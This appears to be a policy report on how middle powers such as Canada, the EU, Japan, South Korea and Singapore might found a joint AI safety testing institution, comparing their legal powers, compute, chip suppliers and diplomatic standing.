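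The most practical part of the agreement is that the two countries will pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A joint testing team would need a secure channel like this, and this one already exists. Unfortunately, it includes the United States and leaves out Japan, South Korea and every EU member. If Britain and Canada became used to sharing their best material this way, other founders might receive less detailed versions. The founders would need a second channel, with common rules for vetting staff.

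### The Canada–EU summit

Canada's most concrete cooperation on AI is with Europe. In December 2025 Canada and the EU signed an AI memorandum covering standards, access to compute and the possible development of advanced models for public purposes such as tracking extreme weather, according to Portugal Global, Portugal's trade agency. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to cooperate on AI security and compute, and in April Finland agreed to explore joining it, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

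Expectations rose in September, when European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen surprised officials on both sides by proposing that Canada become the EU's first associate member, a status that did not exist. Smith (2026), in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*, reported that EU officials hoped to define the status in time for the 2027 summit and imagined Canada and the EU shaping policy together on AI, energy and security.

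A group of Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted the autumn summit in Montreal to outline a Middle Power Charter, under which democracies would defend their independence together and cooperate on essential technologies. The proposal was inspired by the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the postwar order. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) argued that the charter should cover AI. Each country would keep enough computing power, data storage and skilled staff to run its hospitals and banks in a crisis, and would share research and large facilities with the others. Each member could still function if the alliance fell apart. Tapscott also wanted members to license and inspect the most powerful AI systems, and to use their combined influence to seek wider agreements.

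The leaders met on 30 October and instead launched a Canada–EU "Alliance for the Future". In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), they promised to work together on AI infrastructure, including cloud services, compute, data, models and software. The closest thing to the charter was a phrase in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), which describes the alliance as drawing on "a variable geometry of like-minded nations". This wording leaves room for other countries but does not set out how they could join.

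Associate membership is still under negotiation. Before the summit, Stéphane Dion, Canada's former envoy to the EU, predicted that the term would probably be dropped, because Canada would not hand sovereignty to Brussels and the EU would not grant benefits without obligations (Dion (2026), in *Three Proposals on How the 2026 EU–Canada Summit Can Lead*). The term is still in use, but the problem he described remains.

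One result of the summit matters for a founding group. Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which pools supercomputers among its members, and Canadian researchers and companies will be able to use JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful machines. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, so Canada will still depend on American hardware, but the undertaking has a legal basis, a budget and a working service. Canada also takes part in SAFE, the EU's €150 billion fund for military procurement. These commitments are better evidence than any speech that Canada is willing to join such bodies, though in both cases Europeans had already done the hard work of building the institution.

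### How far Canada can go without Washington

The United States has long bought around three-quarters of Canada's goods exports. In June 2026 Carney played down the trade dispute by pointing out that 85% of Canadian exports to the United States remained free of tariffs, according to ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026), but Washington could still end that tariff-free access. Britain trades far less with the United States, its largest customer, and has kept its tax on digital companies and barred under-16s from social media despite American pressure.

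Canada has acted on AI safety despite this dependence. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Carney signed the leaders' call for mandatory testing. On 9 November Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. None of this burdens American companies much, and several of them signed the Paris text too. Canada would find it far harder to support trade sanctions on AI developers or limits on American services. It would be a poor choice to lead a coalition meant to coerce Washington, but it should be able to set up a testing body that American companies find useful.

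Carney has also reportedly been open to American leadership on AI standards, though the evidence is thin. In the autumn, his government agreed to work on standards with Britain and the other Paris signatories. Even if he does hold that view, it need not rule Canada out, because a body that used American technical standards could still run its own tests and reach its own conclusions. The founders should worry more about whether Canada would let the United States decide which partners saw the results.

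### A technical lead and a convener

Britain could credibly lead the technical work. The joint testing team could work beside AISI in London, where much of the necessary staff, equipment and secure space is already in place. Other members may worry that Britain would treat the institution as a branch of AISI. A director from another country and a second test site elsewhere would reassure them.

Canada is the more natural convener. It is on good terms with Europe and Asia, is less of a rival to France than Britain is, and has already signed most of the relevant texts. Britain was not among the first signatories in Paris, although the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that others could still join. Canada could also host a small secretariat. Montreal has hosted the UN's civil aviation agency since the 1940s, and Bengio's research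 community would help with recruitment.

Britain could show it is serious by lending twenty named AISI specialists for three years and paying for them from a budget Parliament has approved. It should also ask Anthropic and OpenAI to amend their agreements so that AISI can share results with listed partners. If the companies refused, the other founders would learn early how much access British membership would bring.

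For Canada, the first sign would be a larger budget for its safety institute. Tripling it would take about C$20 million more a year, a small sum beside the Cohere investment. The second would be a date for negotiations and a draft text. Carney has spent a year telling middle powers to act together, and he could now invite six or eight of them to Montreal to negotiate a text that specifies a budget and who will pay it.

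## France, Germany and the European Union

If Carney convened a meeting in Montreal, he would first have to decide whom to invite from Europe. France and Germany have their own diplomats, budgets and researchers, but they have given the European Union the sole right to sign treaties for them on some subjects.

### Who can sign for Europe

The EU has its own legal personality, so it can join international agreements in its own name. Only the EU can sign trade agreements and agreements that could affect rules it has already adopted for its members. Both the EU and its members can act on research. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

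Who would sign for Europe depends on what the institution does. France could join a testing service that only advised governments, as it joined the network of AI security institutes alongside the EU. If the founding treaty also required developers to submit models or report incidents, it would overlap with the EU's AI Act, and the EU would probably have to sign. The Commission signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on the EU's behalf in 2024. A treaty restricting superintelligence would be more awkward, because its embargoes would fall under EU trade policy, while only the member states could accept its clause on the use of force.

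When a treaty mixes such subjects, the EU and its members usually sign it together, and each national parliament has to ratify it. Canada signed such a treaty, a trade agreement with the EU, in 2016. Several parliaments had still not ratified it nine years later, although most of it has applied provisionally since 2017. The founders could avoid a similar wait with a short treaty that sets up a testing team and binds only governments. France and Germany could sign it on their own, and a clause could let the EU join later.

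For the EU to join, its member governments would have to authorise the Commission to negotiate. They normally decide by qualified majority, at least 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of that population, so they could block a decision with only two mid-sized partners. The European Parliament would also have to consent, because the agreement would create an institutional framework.

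The treaty must also settle how many votes Europe gets. With a single vote, the EU's 450 million people would count the same as Singapore's six million, but with 27 votes the EU could outvote everyone else. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which the EU joined in 1991, has a workable rule. On each subject, either the EU or its member states vote, but not both. When the EU votes, it casts one vote for each of its states that belongs to the organisation. Under this rule, the EU could cast three votes if France, Germany and the Netherlands were founders.

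### What France and Germany bring

| Measure | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | Medium: an institute that coordinates existing agencies | Low: no seat of its own in the international network |
| Compute and energy | Medium: surplus nuclear power, but imported chips | Medium: a leading supercomputer, but expensive power |
| Models and researchers | Medium: Mistral, which the state does not control | Medium: strong research, but no leading developer |
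| Control of a chokepoint | Low | Medium: Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers |
| Money for several years | Low: a large deficit, and pledges that are mostly private | High: low debt and a twelve-year investment fund |
| Standing to convene | High: some of its proposals have become funded bodies | Medium: an alliance with Canada that Finland may join |

Paris-based Mistral is Europe's most valuable AI company, according to *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026). In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Nolan says its models lag behind American ones, and Brookings doubts that it can stand alone because it increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware, on Microsoft's money and customers, and on selling computing capacity. The French government can't order Mistral to share its technology,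 but Mistral releases the weights of many of its models, so a joint institution could host one of those without special access.

Nuclear plants supply roughly two-thirds of France's electricity, and the state owns the company that runs them. France regularly has power to export, which makes it an obvious place for a shared computing site. Crawford and colleagues report that SoftBank said in May it planned to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres. That capacity would belong to a Japanese company, so the founders should not count it as French.

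France's testing institute, INESIA, dates from early 2025. It links the national cybersecurity agency with measurement specialists and computer scientists. It is not a separate legal entity, so its parent agencies would have to lend any staff.

France is strongest as a convener. It helped start the Global Partnership on AI, and at its Paris summit in February 2025, governments, companies and foundations committed an initial $400 million to Current AI, a new body for public-interest AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. France has since taken AI safety to the UN Security Council and gathered governments and companies behind the Paris Call. According to Crawford and colleagues, its AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, has also sought scientific agreements with South Korea and Japan and a joint research centre in New Delhi. France therefore has contacts in the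 Asian countries a founding group would need.

Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again in the spring 2027 presidential election. His successor will probably still want sovereign AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate, called the June 2026 cut-off a "wake-up call", and Attal, Philippe and Bardella reacted similarly. But a president who wanted a French model might have little interest in a treaty organisation, especially a president from Bardella's party, which has long opposed giving power to Brussels. The French constitution requires an act of parliament to ratify a treaty that concerns an international organisation or commits public money. If Macron signed in early 2027, ratification would probably fall to his successor. Before the election, the founders would do better to ask for French testers and a test site, which need no treaty.

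Germany's main assets are its industry and its money. Its carmakers and machine builders hold production data that would help train industrial AI, and its companies make parts that ASML can't replace. Germany has the lowest public debt in the G7 relative to its economy, and in 2025 its parliament approved a twelve-year, €500 billion infrastructure fund. Germany will spend most of the fund at home, but it also shares the cost of JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich that Canadian researchers will soon be able to use.

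Germany has less to offer on models and testing. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, once Germany's hope for a national AI champion. The deal looks like a loss for German sovereignty, but it gives Canada and Germany a shared interest in the combined company's success. Germany has good AI research centres and a capable federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, but it takes part in the network of AI security institutes only through the EU. Friedrich Merz's government has put more effort into industrial competitiveness, and in November 2025 it joined France in asking for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Germany would be better suited to hosting and funding shared compute than to leading the testing team.

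The Netherlands deserves its own invitation because of ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. The EU has a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but national governments issue the export licences and can add controls, as the Dutch did for immersion lithography machines in 2023. Inviting only the EU would leave out the government that decides on those licences. The Netherlands is otherwise a modest AI power. Crawford and colleagues describe plans for a €200 million "AI factory", where companies can use a supercomputer and store data securely, and for a research agency modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA. ASML also became the largest shareholder in the French AI company Mistral in 2025.

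### The AI Act and the AI Office

The EU can compel AI developers to cooperate, at least with its own officials, whereas Britain's testers depend on voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, and its strictest duties apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

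The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, applies these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and the Commission can request access to source code. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market if the risks are serious enough. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

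No other likely founder has powers like these, but they don't extend to routine testing before every release. The AI Office can evaluate a model only when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The powers also cover only models on the EU market, so they would be of little use against a developer that stayed out of that market or that Washington ordered to leave.

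The confidentiality rules would not necessarily stop the Commission from sharing information with the institution. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. A founding treaty could contain such an arrangement, although lawyers would have to decide whether an international testing body counts as a regulator. The Commission could also appoint the institution's specialists as its outside experts. It needs the help, since the contracts it offered in 2025 for technical work on AI safety were worth about €9 million, a small fraction of what Britain's institute spends each year.

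### Europe's money and buying power

EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion each year, about 13.6% of the EU's GDP. But there are more than 250,000 of these authorities, and most just want a system that works at a good price. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would add criteria other than price. According to Nolan, the proposal would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra called the wider package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

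Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share of world AI compute at about 5%, which the AI gigafactories are meant to increase. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise public and private money for AI. The tender for the gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026 with much less public money than the original ambition implied.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI's target for all AI investment, February 2025 |
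| €20 billion | The part of that target meant for gigafactories |
| Up to €10 billion | EU and national money in the July 2026 tender |
| At least €20 billion | Private investment the tender is meant to attract |
| €1 billion | EU money committed so far, which member states must at least match |

The tender's figure of €30 billion is larger than the €20 billion of 2025 only because it includes private money. The EU will promise to buy computing time once the sites open, instead of paying to build them. This promise is worth up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Member states must at least match that sum, and private investors have to finance construction. A further €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which every member government has to approve.

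Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists seven planned sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The operators will need customers for the capacity that governments don't buy, and the tender lets global cloud companies buy it. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore become a main customer of a site that the EU presents as a step towards independence from them. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

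Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no offers had arrived. This may mean little, since bidders often wait until the last moment, but the next extension is more worrying. On 5 November the deadline for one of the tender's two lots moved to February 2027 because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the other lot now have until 30 December.

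A founding group could still benefit from the planned AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the sites will serve users in all the undertaking's participating states, which now include Canada. An institution that wanted reserve computing power for its members' hospitals and power grids could buy computing time at these sites instead of building its own, though probably not before the second half of 2028.

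### Where the members pull apart

The dispute over Pax Silica shows how hard it is to get even a non-binding text through the EU. On 27 March 2026 the member states' ambassadors failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate the EU's membership of Pax Silica. According to Paulic in *Semiconductors*, France would have voted against because it feared that the American-led initiative would mainly serve American economic interests. France denied that it was alone, telling Agence Europe that seven other countries had also asked for clarification (*Pax Silica and semi-conductors*, 2026).

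Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly backed the EU joining Pax Silica, while Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined individually, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. The Commission eventually offered guarantees about the initiative's governance and the member states' role. Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) reports that the EU joined at a summit in Washington on 23 June, and that Germany and the Netherlands also joined in their own names. The process took three months, although the text was not binding. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) still criticises it as too fast, because it went ahead without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

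The argument soon returned when the United States proposed widening Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed the resulting declaration on 15 November, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists neither the EU nor any of its members among them. Several of the EU's most useful potential partners have therefore signed with the United States while Europeans are still debating the terms.

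Rivalry over where to put compute affects the gigafactories directly. The tender allows for up to seven sites, with the sites expected to be in at least seven member states, so there is little room for any country to host two, however much spare electricity it has. Spain's bid brings together the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, Telefónica and other Spanish companies. These bidders have good reason to want the site in Spain, even if a French one would be cheaper to run. Spreading the sites has one technical advantage, since a single grid failure or local dispute couldn't stop all of them.

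EU members also disagree about how far to include outsiders, which will matter more if the institution includes Canada or Japan. France wants strict European preference in defence programmes under the next EU budget. Euractiv's *Douze pays s’opposent à la volonté française d’une préférence européenne* reports that twelve countries, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Finland, oppose this in a joint paper and want to keep the programmes open to allies. The dispute is about weapons, but the same preferences would probably shape the rules for a shared AI model. Before accepting a French host site, the founders should get France to agree in writing that non-European members will have equal access.

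### Whether EU regulation helps or gets in the way

Supporters of the EU's approach can point out that a new institution could start from existing EU rules. The AI Act defines serious incidents and sets duties for developers of the largest models. A 2025 code of practice explains how to meet those duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, though Meta refused. Companies also want to sell to 450 million Europeans, so a test that helped them comply with EU law would be worth much more to them than a certificate that did not help them sell in any market.

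The EU's AI rules also annoy the US government, whose companies build most of the models. Donald Trump has repeatedly criticised EU regulation, and according to WITA his administration has begun formal efforts to undermine European data sovereignty measures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of Europe's cloud market, which gives Washington many ways to apply pressure. The Commission is willing to talk about frontier models, but its spokesman said in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An institution that adopted the AI Act as its rulebook would be drawn into that dispute from the start.

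Likely partners outside the EU don't want to adopt the EU's AI law. Japan's AI law promotes innovation without strict bans, and South Korea describes its own as containing only "the minimum necessary obligations". Both governments would find it hard to justify to their companies a treaty that imposed EU rules. France and Germany, the EU's two largest members, have already asked to delay parts of the EU law, so it is not a stable model either.

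These are strong objections to writing the AI Act into a founding treaty, but they don't apply to the EU using its own law alongside one. The treaty could leave out the Act, and the institution could test models by methods that all its members had agreed on. The AI Office could then accept the results as evidence that a developer had met its testing duties in Europe. Japan would not have to change its law, and an American developer would avoid a separate European test. The Commission would have to confirm in advance which tests it would accept, and the founders should ask it to do so before they offer the EU a seat.

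## Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Europe can offer law, money and some testers to a founding group, but the group would need Japan and South Korea for memory chips and for many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use. Singapore doesn't have that leverage over the supply chain, but both American and Chinese researchers accept its invitations. None of the three governments can risk a serious quarrel with Washington or Beijing.

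| Measure | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | Medium: an institute that helps to lead joint tests | Medium: a young institute with a short record | Medium: practical testing tools and joint tests |
| Compute and energy | Medium: a large site due in 2028, but imported fuel and American chips | Medium: a generous chip budget, but the same two dependencies | Low: little land or spare power |
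| Models and researchers | Medium: strong in robotics, no leading general model | High: several strong models built with state support | Medium: good universities, but a national model built on foreign ones |
| Control of a chokepoint | Medium: materials and tools, partly within reach of American rules | Medium: high-bandwidth memory, which Micron also makes | Low: many chip factories, mostly foreign-owned |
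| Money for several years | Medium: a large programme with yearly reviews | Medium: large sums, meant for national industry | Medium: sound finances, small economy |
| Standing to convene | High: a reporting system that the OECD runs | Medium: a productive summit in 2024, shared with Britain | High: other governments use its methods |

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and persuaded the other members to agree on rules for developers of advanced AI. The Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct with eleven actions, such as testing models before release and marking AI-generated content. The code is voluntary. The G7 later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies follow it, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains.

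The reporting system opened in February 2025. Companies answer questions about their practices under seven themes, from identifying risks to managing incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. A revised version in May 2026 added more tick-boxes beside the written answers, so readers can count the companies that report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026, up from 25 in 2025.

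Companies write these reports about themselves. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, a January 2026 review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues called for clearer evidence of what companies do, as opposed to what they intend. A joint testing team could provide some of that evidence. For example, if a developer reported that its model refused to help with cyberattacks, the team could try to get the model to help with one.

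Governments support the Hiroshima AI Process through a Friends Group, which began in May 2024. The 2025 membership list in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes the United States, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Members have few obligations. The group had 66 members when it met in Tokyo in March 2026, but only 34 took part and nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The action plan they agreed is voluntary.

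Japan has reason to prefer this process to a new institution. On 20 October 2026 the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI, including the risk of losing control of it. They considered a dedicated high-level group, but the chair's statement favoured using existing work, such as the network of AI security institutes and the Hiroshima reports. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news analysis, points out that a new body would reopen the contest over design and leadership, while the existing route lets Japan bring a framework it already runs. Japan would therefore be easier to recruit if the founders adopted the Hiroshima questionnaire as their standard form for developers.

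Japan's AI Safety Institute was founded in February 2024 and is part of a government IT agency. It has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses, and it helped lead the joint exercises of 2025. It cannot compel developers to provide models. Crawford and colleagues report that Japan was among the governments that sought access to Mythos after its release. In June 2026 the government drafted a revised AI plan that promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers on misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Joint access to frontier models may be the most attractive thing a founding group could offer Japan.

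### Noetra and Japan's chip suppliers

Japan's main national AI project belongs to a private company, Noetra. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda own most of Noetra, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. Its 44 investors also include MUFG Bank, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The four main owners and other participants have also lent it engineers, so companies that compete in other markets already share staff.

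Noetra wants to build AI for robots and factories. In the year to March 2027 it will start developing a reasoning model with advanced Japanese ability. By fiscal 2028 it plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world. Noetra expects to start building its data centre in April 2027, but most of its computing power won't arrive until the centre opens, which it expects in June 2028, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Until then it will use other Japanese providers for computing power. Even the smaller of the EU's planned gigafactories would each have more than two and a half times as many chips.

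The industry ministry's programme behind Noetra commits ¥1 trillion, a little over $6 billion, with ¥387.3 billion of it in the first year, according to *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (IDC, 2026). But *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory* (Tom's Hardware) reports that funding after the second year depends on annual reviews. NVIDIA (2026) says Noetra will make its trained models broadly available to domestic developers and companies. A founding group would need those terms extended to all its members before it relied on the models.

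Japan's chip suppliers are already indispensable. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for the most advanced lithography. Japanese companies also supply most of those chemicals and about half of the world's silicon wafers. The government has more influence over these companies than the Dutch government has over ASML. A state-backed fund bought JSR, a leading maker of the chemicals, in 2024, and the government has restricted chemical exports before. Japan therefore comes closer than any other candidate to a high grade for its chokepoints. It gets a medium because American rules cover some of its equipment, and because it could hardly withhold supplies from the United States, which defends it.

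### South Korea's competing model programmes

In August 2026 the Korean start-up Motif Technologies had the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but the science ministry eliminated the company from the country's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. The project, launched in 2025, is a contest in which the government lends Nvidia chips to several teams and drops some of them after each round. Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the second round. Experts and users awarded the rest, and the ministry said Motif scored lower on practical use, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

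The four teams averaged 22.5 points out of 40 on benchmarks and 28.8 out of 35 from the experts. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the contest, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The teams have released the weights of several models, so a joint institution could test and host them.

Stanford's AI Index first listed 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese and five Korean, according to The Korea Times (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that Stanford agreed to raise the Korean figure to eight after South Korea's science ministry asked for another check. The ministry now gives the totals as 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean. South Korea ranks third on either count, but China has more than four times as many models.

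South Korea's project first aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. After Mythos appeared, officials accepted that the field had changed, and they now plan a separate frontier programme starting in March 2027. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and that companies will have to match the government's investment.

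Korean experts doubt that it makes sense to run both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little use for the first project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal and timetable, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)). These doubts could make Seoul more open to a partner such as Japan's Noetra, which plans to have almost three times as many chips.

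Money is not the immediate obstacle for South Korea. Its government more than tripled its AI budget to 9.9 trillion won in 2026, and President Lee Jae Myung has proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (Stan, 2026). But this spending is for industry, and Crawford and colleagues report that the country's "core national policy goal" is to join the United States and China as one of three AI superpowers. A government with that ambition may not see itself as a middle power.

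### Memory chips and the AI Basic Act

SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a new memory factory takes years to build. But Washington has strong leverage over both companies. American export rules restrict sales of this memory to China even when it is made in South Korea. Both companies also run factories in China that make older kinds of memory and need American tools. In 2025 the United States replaced their standing permission to import those tools with yearly approvals. Seoul would put those approvals at risk if it withheld memory from American customers.

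South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess risks and set up a system for handling safety incidents. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The more useful rule for a founding group requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, so officials would know whom to contact if an American model caused trouble in a Korean hospital. Britain, Canada and Japan have no equivalent AI law.

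### Seoul's bid to host AI bodies

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release models whose most serious risks they could not control. Leaders also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, which led to the international network of institutes.

South Korea now wants to host permanent AI institutions. In March 2026 it signed a letter of intent with six UN bodies for a "Global AI Hub", which would apply AI to problems such as climate change, health, food and refugees. Five multilateral development banks have since expressed interest, according to ETNews' *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026). The plan is still at an early stage. 박 (2026), in *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*, reports that the government has set aside 500 million won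 (less than $400,000) to choose a site, and expects Korean cities to compete for it. Kookmin University in Seoul has already opened a smaller hub with the United Nations University for research on AI governance, according to Seoul Shinmun's *국민대, 국내 최초 유엔대 협력 연구거점 'UNU 허브' 설립* (2026).

South Korea has more to gain from a new body than Japan does, because it is outside the G7. When the G7's digital ministers met in October 2026, France invited South Korea to the session on protecting young people but not to the one on AI security. A founding group could offer South Korea a seat and perhaps a headquarters. But the founders should keep any testing body separate from the Global AI Hub, because UN bodies serve all their members, including China and Russia, and could not easily restrict confidential test results to a small group.

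### How Singapore leads through trust

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier AI developer. It gains influence by preparing material that other governments can use. Its small size helps, because few governments fear that it will dominate the result.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 shows how this works. The government invited more than 100 people from eleven countries, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions, and asked them what safety research the world needed. They sorted the answer into three areas:

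- **Assessment:** measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause.
- **Development:** designing systems that do what people intend, and checking that they do.
- **Control:** monitoring a system in use and stopping it if it misbehaves.

The group looked for research that rivals could share without losing an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. For example, a method for checking that an AI agent obeys a shutdown order helps everyone who runs such agents. The invitations went to experts, not governments, which probably made agreement easier but meant that the document bound no government and came with no common budget.

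Singapore also releases open-source testing tools. AI Verify, launched in 2022, helps companies check their systems against common principles, and Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, tests applications built on language models. These tools would suit a ministry checking a hospital chatbot, but they can't replace the specialist work of finding out whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does more of the underlying research.

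Singapore's bilateral agreements are mostly technical. In 2023 it worked with the American standards agency on a "crosswalk", a table that matches the checks in AI Verify with those in the American risk framework. A company can then use work done for one system to satisfy the other. In a single month of 2024, Singapore signed a cooperation agreement on AI safety with Britain and an arrangement with the EU's AI Office. A joint institution could use crosswalks to reconcile its members' rules without asking them to change their laws.

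The other candidates would struggle to match Singapore's reach among smaller states. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and the group has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI handbook for the group in 2024. In the same year ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance while Singapore chaired the meeting of its digital ministers. Turobov and colleagues call ASEAN's approach "multi-alignment", which means working with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that no single power dominates.

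Singapore also maintains ties with both the United States and China. It buys American fighter jets and hosts American warships, but it also holds a regular digital policy dialogue with China. In 2025 its national AI programme released a Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. This balance can fail. Also in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, which drew attention to its role as a trading hub. If Washington came to see Singapore as a route for smuggling chips to China, Singapore would lose much of its credibility.

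### American protection and Chinese trade

The United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and promises to defend both countries, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Neither country has a substitute for that protection against China or North Korea. Singapore has no mutual defense treaty with the United States, but its armed forces rely heavily on American equipment and training. All three countries also depend on American AI models and on Nvidia's chips.

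China is the largest trading partner of all three countries and has punished two of them economically. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities restricted tourism and closed Korean-owned shops. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. The United States has also used trade to apply pressure, and in 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion there and South Korea $350 billion to obtain lower tariffs.

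The three governments tend to join American initiatives early. All three signed November's US-led declaration on AI supply chains, which came four days before an American–Chinese summit in Shenzhen. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the declaration as a message to China. Brookings thinks Washington might use security relationships to discourage allies from joining a separate middle-power effort. Washington may not need to do so explicitly, because officials in Tokyo and Seoul know the risk and would probably consult the Americans before joining one.

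Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection. They could still take part in joint testing, which American companies and officials could also use, but they can't join the proposed superintelligence treaty for now because it would require them to threaten the United States with sanctions.

### Why Tokyo and Seoul distrust each other

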